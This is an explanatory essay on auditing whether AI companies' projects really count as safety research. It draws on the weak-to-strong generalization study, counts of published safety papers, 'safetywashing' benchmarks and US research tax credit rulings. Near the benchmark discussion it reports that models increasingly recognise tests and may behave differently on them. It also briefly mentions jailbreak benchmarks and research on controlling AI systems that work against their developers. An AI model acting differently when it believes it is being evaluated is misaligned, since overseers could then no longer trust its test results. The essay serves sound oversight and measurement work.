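In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published its results on weak supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). The paper addresses a weakness of human feedback. People can judge a short answer, but they can't reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code do what the user wanted. No superhuman model existed to experiment on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

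For each task, they trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained the large model on these flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a large model on the correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The measure they called performance gap recovered is

(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct answers − small model).

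For example, the small model might get 60 percent of answers right, while the large model gets 90 percent when trained on correct answers and 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels. The gap recovered is then 15/30, or 50 percent. A large model that only copied the small model would recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task.

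| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | Best improvement they found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on topics such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap in model size |
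| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but above 40% when the two models were close in size | Using a chain of models, each supervising the next larger one, helped most with the largest models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

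The results were weakest on the third task, which human feedback depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in deployed systems, because none worked in every setting.

They also warned that even the good results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might copy their human supervisors' mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiments weren't very good at copying the small models. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added the small model's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to almost nothing, and from about 80 percent to 5 percent with the confidence method. The results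 might also be too optimistic because the large models had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks during pre-training, which a superhuman model couldn't do for superhuman tasks.

### Whether it fits the July 2023 plan

The weak-to-strong generalization project closely matches OpenAI's Superalignment announcement of July 2023. The announcement listed "generalization" among the new team's research topics and described it as understanding and controlling how models "generalize our oversight to tasks we can't supervise". Burns and colleagues adopted the July plan in an appendix and presented their method as one way to align the first AI system able to do alignment research. In a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) introduced the paper as the team's first.

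The announcement, published five months before the paper, is therefore the nearest thing to a public charter for either project. It isn't a full charter, because it describes a whole programme and doesn't mention an experiment with weak and strong models. It also refers to ideas that had "shown promise in preliminary experiments", so part of this work could be older than the team. The compute log would show when the first weak-to-strong job ran. By comparison, the "Safety" heading on *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the OpenAI web page that presented the paper, is weak evidence, because OpenAI chose the heading after it had the results.

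The same result could also make products cheaper, because good labels are expensive and a method that gets strong performance from poor labels would save a company money on almost any model it trains. Burns and colleagues recognized this and suggested a practical milestone of getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make alignment "much simpler and cheaper today". They thought some usefulness of this kind would suggest the research was on the right track, but warned that alignment researchers often prioritize usefulness today over methods that will still work on stronger systems.

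A later paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), is a theoretical study with alignment in mind. It derives limits on the strong model's performance, which depend mainly on the quality of its weak supervisor and on the training objective, and it warns that too much training makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) also describes its approach as weak-to-strong generalization, but uses it to train models when good data is scarce. It also describes a weaker learner improving under a stronger source, the reverse of the original set-up.

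The 2025 papers are weak evidence of OpenAI's own purpose, because a company doesn't control what outsiders do with a published idea. OpenAI's funding is stronger evidence. Through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and it listed weak-to-strong generalization as a direction it wanted to fund. That supports a safety purpose, but the most informative record would be an internal one that shows whether any product team used the method and when.

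### Reading a charter beside other records

A charter shows only the purpose a team declared, and the team can choose one that fits the results after seeing them. If InstructGPT had become more truthful but not more popular with customers, its researchers could have written a good paper about truthfulness, and outsiders would not have known that popularity was the original goal.

Teams write even early charters with a particular reader in mind. A team that needs approval from a manager who worries about safety commitments will emphasise safety. A safety team that needs chips from a manager who worries about the next launch may emphasise products, making its project look less like safety research than it is. Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute, so that team could have been tempted to do this.

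The funding request helps correct for this, because it shows what the team told the people who controlled the budget. Suppose the team writes about superhuman systems in the charter for a weak-to-strong project, but about cutting the cost of labelling ChatGPT's training data in its request for 2,000 chips. The auditor should then ask which argument convinced the managers. If they granted nothing, the charter shows only what the team hoped to do.

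The success measure is harder to write for show, because the team has to work towards it. Burns and colleagues measured how much of a strong model's ability a weak supervisor could bring out. A team mainly interested in cheaper labels would more likely have measured accuracy per dollar. The InstructGPT researchers mainly measured how often people preferred the model's answers on customers' prompts. A product team would also choose that measure, although the researchers tested truthfulness, toxicity and bias too. If its charter had set a target only for preference, and the safety tests came later, the case for calling the project safety research would be weaker.

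Review notes show what managers cared about once there were results. When the experiments on ChatGPT preferences recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, a reviewer could have asked whether the method would ever work for superhuman systems, or when ChatGPT could use it. Both questions are legitimate, but if reviewers only asked about ChatGPT, the project would be hard to call safety research.

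A company's reasons for stopping or continuing a project are often clearer than its reasons for starting it, because by then it has to choose which of the project's benefits matter most. If weak-to-strong work continued after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, the auditor would want to know which team funded it and what its new managers expected to get from it. If the work stopped, it would matter whether the recorded reason was that the method had failed on harder tasks or that the product teams had no use for it.

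Finally, the auditor should find out who inside the company used the result, perhaps by searching the code for later training runs. For human feedback, that would be the teams that trained ChatGPT. Later use is evidence of the project's effect and should not by itself overturn a good early charter. But if a team promised its result to a product group before the project began, that promise is also evidence of purpose.

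### The removal test

An auditor can combine these records to ask whether the managers would have approved the proposal they saw, with the same staff and compute, if it had offered no safety benefit. The auditor can then ask whether they would have approved it if it had offered the safety benefit but no product benefit.

| Approved without the safety benefit? | Approved without the product benefit? | How to classify the project |
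|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Safety research by purpose |
| Yes | No | Product work, even if it also makes the system safer |
| Yes | Yes | Dual-purpose, and the company would have done it anyway |
| No | No | Dual-purpose, and it needed both benefits to go ahead |

Weak-to-strong generalization probably belongs in the first row. The researchers had correct labels for their tasks but deliberately withheld them from the strong model, which makes sense as a rehearsal for supervising superhuman systems. A team that only wanted to save money on labels would have had little reason to choose supervisors so much weaker than the model. The project would fit the plan OpenAI announced in July even without the product benefit.

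InstructGPT more likely belongs in the third row. Christiano recalls that earlier work on language models had made the method look nearly ready for production, so managers had good reason to expect a better product and would probably have approved the project even without a safety benefit. They might well also have approved some version without the product benefit, since the alignment team had wanted to try the method on language models for years, but that version wouldn't have needed thousands of customers' prompts. The 2017 project is harder to place. Its backflipping robot had little value as a product, but researchers with no interest in alignment might also have wanted reinforcement learning to work without a hand-written reward.

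Classifying by effect would give different answers. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would certainly exclude InstructGPT from the safety total and might also exclude the weak-to-strong work. The third row matters most for a promise such as OpenAI's, because a company that fills its safety share with projects it would have funded anyway has spent nothing extra to keep the promise.

The test's main weakness is that nobody records what a manager would have decided about a proposal that never existed. If the auditor asks the managers afterwards, they will probably remember caring about safety, whether or not they did.

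Comparisons with real decisions are more reliable. Suppose that over two years a company approved 4 of 20 proposals that offered only a safety benefit, 15 of 20 that offered only a product benefit, and 16 of 20 that offered both. Adding a product benefit to a safety proposal raised its chances from 20 to 80 percent, while adding a safety benefit to a product proposal raised them only from 75 to 80. This would be only rough evidence that the company's dual-purpose projects owe their approval mostly to the product benefit, because proposals also differ in quality and cost. To make the comparison, the auditor needs records of the rejected proposals as well as the approved ones.

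The company sometimes runs the test by accident when it cancels a product, and the auditor can then see whether the safety projects attached to that product survive. The auditor can also give edited copies of old proposals to company managers who have never seen them, and ask how the managers would rank the proposals against other projects from the same quarter.

The answer can change during a project, so the auditor should repeat the test whenever the company renews the budget. Human feedback might have counted as safety research in 2017, when few people believed it was practical, but that wouldn't justify counting the human-feedback stage of a chatbot's training in 2026.

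## Publication records: counting safety papers by company

Companies keep their charters and compute logs internal, but anyone can count their published papers. Several researchers have used such counts to study how much of the AI companies' work concerns safety, or what kinds of safety work they do. The results depend heavily on how the researchers sort the papers and on what the companies choose to publish.

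### A count by title

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from 8 January 2026, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (from 2016 on), 86 from Anthropic's (from 2021 on) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index (from 2023 on). Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, used each title to estimate the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how likely a publication was to be about safety at each date.

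The curves rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind and fell for Anthropic. The author concluded that OpenAI deserves more credit than it gets, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023. But the author added that Anthropic's curve might have fallen only because its product teams, such as the one behind its programming tool Claude Code, had more to announce, while its share of safety research stayed the same.

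The post warns against comparing the companies too directly. Companies use their blogs for work they want people to notice, whereas DeepMind's index just lists papers, so DeepMind's share is probably closer to how its researchers spend their time. OpenAI also seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts on its blog. OpenAI's 59 posts average only about six a year, so classifying one differently would change its share for a typical year by about 17 percentage points.

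Readers found a bigger problem with the Anthropic figures, which left out the separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. One reader listed 15 missing posts and said there were many others. If half of the original 86 posts were about safety, adding 15 safety posts would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent. Several of the missing posts date from 2025, so their absence could explain part of the downward trend. The author agreed that a second version should include them.

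Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety. Because the companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better language models, this reader thought only private data could show how much of their language model research is about safety. The author had expected at least the successful results to be published after about six months.

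### A hand-sorted count and a larger one

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted papers by hand for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They covered the same three companies from January 2022 to July 2024, so their findings do not cover later papers. They searched the companies' websites and the preprint server arXiv, and included a preprint only if its first author worked at one of the companies. They read titles and abstracts, and the rest of the paper when they were unsure.

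This left 80 papers, of which 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about making models more robust to unusual inputs and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. None were about controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other research, so their mapping can't show what share of the total was about safety.

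The total depends on how safety research is defined. The human-feedback category, 39 percent of the papers, includes the weak-to-strong paper, but it also covers methods that make chatbots more useful. An auditor who classified strictly by effect might remove most of the category. Hand-sorting can't recover papers that the search missed. A fault in the code left relevant preprints out of the first version, and Delaney and colleagues published a correction that September.

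Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). The researchers kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "trust", which roughly halved the collection. A language model then rejected about two thirds of the remainder, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The researchers name three different OpenAI models when describing this work, so it would be hard to repeat exactly.

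By this count, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, the paper counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

The unadjusted share of safety papers among the corporate papers is 15 percent, or 383 out of 2,540. The paper lists 383 corporate safety papers and 2,157 corporate papers under "All Generative AI". The safety and "All Generative AI" figures for companies and universities add up to exactly 9,439, so the 2,157 must leave out the safety papers. Dividing 383 by 2,157 gives 18 percent, which overstates the share.

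| Count | What counts as safety | What it is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By title, 2026 | Whatever a language model took to be safety from the title | Blog posts at two companies, indexed papers at the third | Rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, falling at Anthropic |
| By hand, 2024 | Preventing large-scale accidents and misuse | Safety papers only | 39% on human feedback, 24% on interpretability |
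| By keyword and language model, 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias, privacy and harms from products in use | Generative AI papers | 16% at companies, 12% at universities |

Strauss and colleagues use a broad definition, which raises the share they report. They also count only generative AI papers, which probably raises it further by excluding much of the DeepMind scientific work that the title count includes. The counts aren't fully independent, since Strauss and colleagues took some of their OpenAI and Anthropic papers from the dataset behind the 2024 mapping.

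Counting citations would give more weight to influential papers, but one flawed record can greatly change a company's total. The 2025 dataset includes the InstructGPT paper only as an earlier version without citations. Strauss and colleagues put the paper's citations at 13,000, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research they counted.

### Errors in sorting

Suppose a company has published 100 papers, 20 of them about safety, and a classifier labels 90 percent of each kind correctly. It finds 18 of the safety papers but also labels 8 of the other 80 as safety papers. Its safety list therefore has 26 papers, and nearly a third of them don't belong there.

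Such a sorter pulls every share towards 50 percent. A true share of 5 percent becomes 14, and a true share of 80 percent becomes 74. This makes companies look more alike than they are and trends look flatter. A rise from 10 to 30 percent, for example, would appear as a rise from 18 to 34.

An auditor who knows how often the sorter is right can correct for this. If *h* is the share of safety papers it recognises and *f* is the share of other papers it mistakes for safety, then

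true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Here that is (26 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 20 percent. To estimate *h* and *f*, someone has to read a random sample of the papers, including ones the sorter rejected. The model's classifications for the title count are public, so anyone could do this there.

Classifying papers by title alone probably causes many errors. The weak-to-strong generalization paper is subtitled "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision", so a model could easily mistake it for capabilities research.

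### Unpublished work

An outsider can measure sorting errors but can't see what a company leaves unpublished. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 projects are safety work, and that it publishes 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. The public sees 6 safety papers and 9 others, so safety seems to be 40 percent of the company's research when it is really 10 percent. The sorter from the last example would put the safety share of these 15 papers at 42 percent instead of 40, so in this case selective publication distorts the figure far more than sorting errors do.

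The distortion depends on how much more likely the company is to publish safety work than other work. Here it is six times as likely. If it were twice as likely, a public share of 40 percent would mean a true share of 25 percent. If the companies were three times as likely to publish safety work, the 16 percent that Strauss and colleagues found would mean a true share of about 6 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio.

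The ratio probably overstates safety's share of the research, because companies improve their reputation by publishing good safety research but help competitors by publishing good capabilities research. But companies also have reasons to hold back safety papers. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defences can help attackers, and that dual-purpose results can help rivals or foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. Strauss and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to withhold findings that could hurt their products. If 4 of the 10 safety projects found serious faults in a product and the company withheld those 4, its models would look safer in the public record than its own researchers knew them to be.

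The ratio could change quickly if a company changes its publication rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its controls on research papers. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an article about that report, says the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. It is unclear how much the rules affect safety papers, although the person who made the title count had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that getting permission to publish was becoming more difficult.

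An embargo can change the share of a company's published papers that are about safety, even if its research stays the same. Suppose a company finishes 10 safety papers and 40 others every six months and publishes them all, so 20 percent are about safety. It then starts holding back half of the other papers for six months. In the first half-year it publishes 10 safety papers and 20 others, and the safety share rises to 33 percent. In the next, it publishes the 20 delayed papers alongside 10 safety papers and 20 new others, and the share returns to 20 percent. Anyone who stopped counting after the first half-year could mistake the delay for a shift towards safety research.

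Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of public papers had already fallen steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggested this was because of competitive secrecy and DeepMind's move from pure research towards Google's Gemini products. According to figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but the only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time.

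### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A safety paper can also present progress in capability as progress in safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing". Their paper, *Safetywashing*, looked for this in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores, and each model's total on it became its capability score.

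They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

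| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | GPQA, QuALITY | 78%, 89% |
| Resisting text written or altered to confuse a model | ANLI, AdvGLUE | 82%, 66% |
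| Bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −37%, 29%, 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then report the gain as safety progress. The correlation can also depend on how researchers calculate a score. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, because it improves when a model gets more answers right. A score that measured only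 the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a 20 percent correlation.

This matters for paper counts because people often judge whether a paper is about safety by who wrote it. Ren and colleagues call this "safety by association" and write that work from safety teams or famous safety researchers is often labeled safety research by default, even when it is close to ordinary capabilities research.

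A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods, and Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability. They conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. It isn't a flaw either if scores fall as capability rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rightly count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

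adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, presented the findings on LessWrong, where readers questioned the method. One, shash42, argued that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two could rise together without the benchmark measuring capability. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks researchers choose and don't show cause, but defended them as a practical starting point.

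Later work supports both sides. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores, sometimes negatively, than with scores on other benchmarks in their own category. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, followed reasoning scores more closely than it followed other bias scores. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say, and a model might answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning. But tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, did measure something separate from capability.

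Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed how much the choice of models can affect a result. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of AI agents tended to do worse on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, and beat five of the 21 real models.

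To find out whether a paper's method improved safety, an auditor should look for tests of the same model with and without it. This largely rules out a bigger model as the source of the gain, but the method itself may have made the model more capable, so the auditor also needs capability scores with and without the method. Even then, the results may not hold in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and may behave differently on them.

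### What the company's own records would add

With a list of all research projects, including unpublished ones, the auditor could estimate how often the company publishes each kind of work. The auditor could take a random sample of the unpublished projects and sort them by the same definition as the papers. To check that the list is complete, the auditor could compare it with the account tags in the compute log. A tag with heavy compute use that matches no project on the list needs an explanation.

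If DeepMind requires several approvals, it should have records of who reviewed each paper, when, and what they decided. These records could mislead an auditor who used them alone. In the example of 100 projects, suppose researchers submitted 7 safety papers, of which the company approved 6, and 12 other papers, of which it approved 9. The approval rates are 86 and 75 percent, so the company appears to treat the two groups almost equally. But it published 60 percent of its safety projects and only 10 percent of the others, because most of the other teams never submitted anything. They may have expected the company to reject their papers.

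A company's reasons for refusing to publish a paper help show whether the paper was safety research. If managers blocked it because it would help attackers, that fits the safety label. If they blocked it because it would help a competitor build a better model, they thought the work had capability value, and the auditor should probably count it as dual-purpose even if the company lists it under safety.

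Finally, the auditor could match each paper to the compute jobs used for it. Suppose the 6 published safety papers used 2,000 chip-hours each and the 9 others used 20,000 each. Safety would account for 40 percent of the papers but only about 6 percent of the compute. Because some safety research needs few chips, the auditor should also ask how many months each author spent on each paper.

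## Research tax credits: how auditors test a research label

Tax auditors also have to decide whether a company's work counts as research. The United States has offered a tax credit for research since 1981, so a company can save money by calling a project research. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can demand internal records that readers of published papers never see. If the company disputes the IRS's decision, a court rules on it and publishes its reasons.

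Section 41 of the tax code sets the regular credit at 20 percent of a company's qualified research expenses above a base amount. These expenses are mainly wages, supplies, rented computers and payments to contractors. The base depends on the company's earlier research spending and its sales, and can't be less than half of the current year's expenses. A company with $10 million of qualifying expenses can therefore claim at most $1 million.

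### Four tests and the 80 percent rule

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) list four requirements for qualified research:

- The company must face uncertainty. It doesn't yet know whether it can develop or improve a product, how to do so, or which design is right, and it spends the money to find out.
- The work must rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
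- The company must intend to use the results in a new or improved "business component", meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses in its business.
- Substantially all of the research activities must belong to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Each business component has to pass all four tests separately. Some work never counts, including research after commercial production has begun, adapting a product to one customer's needs, routine data collection and ordinary quality control.

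Treasury regulations define "substantially all" as at least 80 percent. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, Brennan (2023) explains that the denominator of this fraction is all the research activity on the component, not counting excluded work and ordinary production, and the numerator is the part of that activity that belongs to a process of experimentation. That process can include designing and modelling as well as testing.

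Suppose a shipyard spends 1,000 hours on research for a new tanker, and 700 of them are part of a process of experimentation. The tanker fails the test at 70 percent. Under the "shrinking-back rule", the auditor then applies the tests to the most significant part of the tanker, and if necessary to smaller and smaller parts. If 300 of the hours went into a towing bridle and 270 of those were experimentation, the bridle passes at 90 percent and the shipyard can claim for it. If 800 of the 1,000 hours had been experimentation, the whole tanker would have passed, including the 200 hours that were not experimentation.

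### Siemer Milling

Siemer Milling, a flour company in Illinois, claimed research credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for the tax years ending in May 2011 and May 2012. In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner*, Judge Buch (2019) rejected both claims in full. The company had listed seven projects, two of which ran in both years.

| Project | What Siemer was trying to do | Tests it failed |
|---|---|---|
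| Heat treatment | Make cake flour without chlorine, low-bacteria flour without chemicals and natural substitutes for modified starch | Experimentation |
| Pulsewave | Mill grain with a new machine that uses shock waves | Uncertainty (first year only), science, experimentation |
| Wheat hybrids | Find out which new varieties suited its products | Business component, experimentation |
| Ozone | Disinfect grain during milling | Experimentation |
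| Littleford Day | Find a system for toasting wheat and bran | Science, experimentation |
| Whole wheat | Produce an ultrafine whole wheat flour | Science, experimentation |
| Hydration | Put moisture back into flour without encouraging mould | Experimentation |

Siemer's accounting firm had prepared a "credit study" for each year from interviews with employees and documents such as test orders, recipes and lab results. Many of the documents were undated, and nobody could say who had written them. The IRS objected to the studies as hearsay, so the judge accepted only the wage summaries as proof of what they described. He added that the studies would not have been enough anyway because they contained too little about experiments. Siemer called only one witness who had worked on the projects, its vice president of production.

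In its ozone project, Siemer added ozone at several stages of milling, tested samples from each stage and compared them with untreated grain. Judge Buch found that Siemer had only described these steps, without saying what theory it was testing or how the data had changed its approach. He was looking for a methodical plan in which the company tests a hypothesis, analyses the data, refines the hypothesis and tests it again. Siemer may have done all this. A dated page recording what it expected ozone to do, and another recording what it changed after the first results, would probably have helped more than many lab reports.

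Buch rejected some of the IRS's arguments. The IRS said that Siemer couldn't have relied on engineering or science because it employed nobody with the title of engineer or a relevant engineering degree, and Buch answered that the law requires no particular degree. He was also unpersuaded by the IRS's claim that a company couldn't face the same uncertainty for more than a year. An auditor of safety labels should likewise avoid treating a missing job title as proof that someone did no safety research.

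### Little Sandy Coal

Little Sandy Coal owned a shipyard that built 11 vessels of kinds it had never built. The company claimed the research credit for all of them, and both sides agreed to treat a tanker and a dry dock as representative. For the tanker alone, it claimed about $2.5 million in production wages and $3.9 million in supplies.

The company estimated its employees' research share in two ways. For the tanker's production workers, a technician estimated from time records that 87 percent of their time went into work on items that differed from an earlier tanker. For managers, engineers and draftsmen, the company multiplied each person's total wages by an estimated research percentage. It used 60 percent for its lead engineer, for example, and a colleague testified that this was "reasonable". These estimates came to $609,276 for all 11 vessels, and the company didn't break the total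 down by vessel.

The appeals court upheld the Tax Court's decision to refuse the credit. The 87 percent measured the share of work that went into new parts, but the rule concerns the share of research activity that was experimentation. A welder who builds a new kind of part from a finished drawing isn't experimenting. The estimates for office staff relied on what colleagues thought was fair and weren't divided by vessel, so nobody could calculate the 80 percent fraction for any one ship. It was also unclear when uncertainty about each design ended and ordinary construction began, which left the denominator in doubt.

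Brennan accepted that the company may well have experimented on some parts. The dry dock's outer side plate, for instance, went through five design revisions. But the company had claimed whole ships and lacked detailed records for the parts, so it received no credit, even for research it had probably done. The court said it needed "documentation of time spent on such activities" (quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Life After Little Sandy*). It also advised other companies to document research on individual parts in case the whole product doesn't qualify.

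The court also explained that a court may estimate the cost of qualified research only after the company has proved that the research took place. An auditor could treat safety claims the same way, accepting a rough figure for the hours spent on a well-documented alignment project but rejecting a precise-looking figure of 60 percent that rests only on a manager's memory. The federal rule on salaries charged to grants also limits the use of advance estimates.

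### A chicken producer's partial win

In February 2026 a poultry business, George's of Missouri, persuaded the Tax Court that some of its trials were research. Judge Greaves (2026), in *George v. Commissioner*, framed the question as "which came first, the research or the research credit study?" The company had claimed more than $4.4 million in credits, according to *R&D Tax Credits*, an analysis by the law firm Taft. It made the claims by amending old tax returns after its accountant referred it to a consultant. The IRS argued that the seven trials were routine data collection, later relabeled as research.

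The Tax Court accepted some of a chicken producer's trials as research and rejected others. Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026) reports that the court allowed research expenses of $5.1 million for 2012, almost $7.3 million for 2013 and more than $1.9 million for 2014. The qualifying trials included work on feed additives, vaccines and genetic lines. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the court's findings depended entirely on the quality of the company's documentation.

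George's had an advantage over the flour miller because poultry producers earn about a penny a pound and measure everything. It recorded each flock's feed deliveries, weights and deaths, and its costs to a fraction of a penny. It also used these data to pay its growers, who earned more if their birds did better than average, so a grower could have noticed a wrong number and complained. Records that a business relies on for other purposes are harder to invent than records it makes for a tax claim. But George's kept such figures for every flock, so the figures alone couldn't show that someone had set up a trial. Showing that took other evidence from the time and testimony from people involved. Mondaq's *6 Critical Actions To Take Before An R&D Credit Audit* says this evidence supported some of the claimed research but not the rest.

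The company also needed figures for its past research, because the credit rewards increases. KPMG reports that the court rejected estimates of that earlier spending where they lacked an adequate factual basis, which lowered the credit rate. Mark Chen described a shift of OpenAI's computing towards safety, but there is no published baseline for it. Under the tax approach, the shift would count for less until OpenAI documented how much computing it had previously used for safety.

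### Section G of Form 6765

Companies claim the credit on Form 6765, and Section G of that form is for details about each business component. Section G is optional for tax years that began before 2026 and mandatory for later ones, so most companies will first have to complete it on returns they file in 2027. Small businesses that take the credit against payroll tax are exempt, and so are companies that claim it on an original return and have no more than $1.5 million in research expenses and $50 million in average sales.

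Everyone else must list their largest components until the list covers 80 percent of their research expenses or reaches 50 components. For each, they give a name that matches their books and the amounts spent on supplies, rented computers and contractors. They also split wages among people who did the research, people who directly supervised it and people who directly supported it. They combine the remaining components on one line.

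In *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, Hehle (2026) warns accountants that their usual method of spreadsheets and interviews wasn't designed for Section G. Siemer's accountants relied mainly on interviews and documents they collected for the study, which would make it difficult to split wages by component years later. Section G should therefore encourage companies to keep better records. But an original return needs only names, categories and dollar amounts, not evidence of experimentation, so an auditor still has to look for that evidence in the company's files.

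A similar form for safety claims would be useful, but the limit of 50 would work poorly for a large AI company. If OpenAI's roughly 300 research projects were all the same size, the top 50 would cover only 17 percent of the spending, and the other 83 percent would be reported in the combined line. A random sample weighted by compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, would avoid this problem.

If an AI developer claims the research tax credit for rented computers, its tax return will divide part of its compute bill by project. A developer that rents whole clusters might not qualify, because the computers must be off its premises and it can be neither their operator nor their primary user. Tax returns are confidential, so the public wouldn't see the breakdown, but the company would have to be able to produce it.

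### The tax credit beside a safety label

| | Research tax credit | Safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Four tests in law, with regulations and court rulings | None in law; the company chooses one and may not say which |
| Unit | The business component, or a part of it | Whatever the company names: a team, a project, a job, a paper |
| Threshold | 80 percent of the research activity | None |
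| Burden of proof | On the company | In practice, on whoever doubts the label |
| Documents | The company must keep detailed records, and the IRS can demand them | The company mostly decides what to keep and show |
| Penalty | Loss of the credit, plus 20 percent of the underpaid tax for negligence or a large understatement | None for the label itself, though misleading investors or regulators can be illegal |

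The defined unit may be the easiest of these to borrow. Suppose a company trains its flagship model partly on tasks that teach it not to cheat, and counts the entire training run as safety research. The shipyard did the same when it claimed whole ships because some of their parts were new. An auditor could apply the shrinking-back rule and count only the compute used for those tasks, or for experiments on them.

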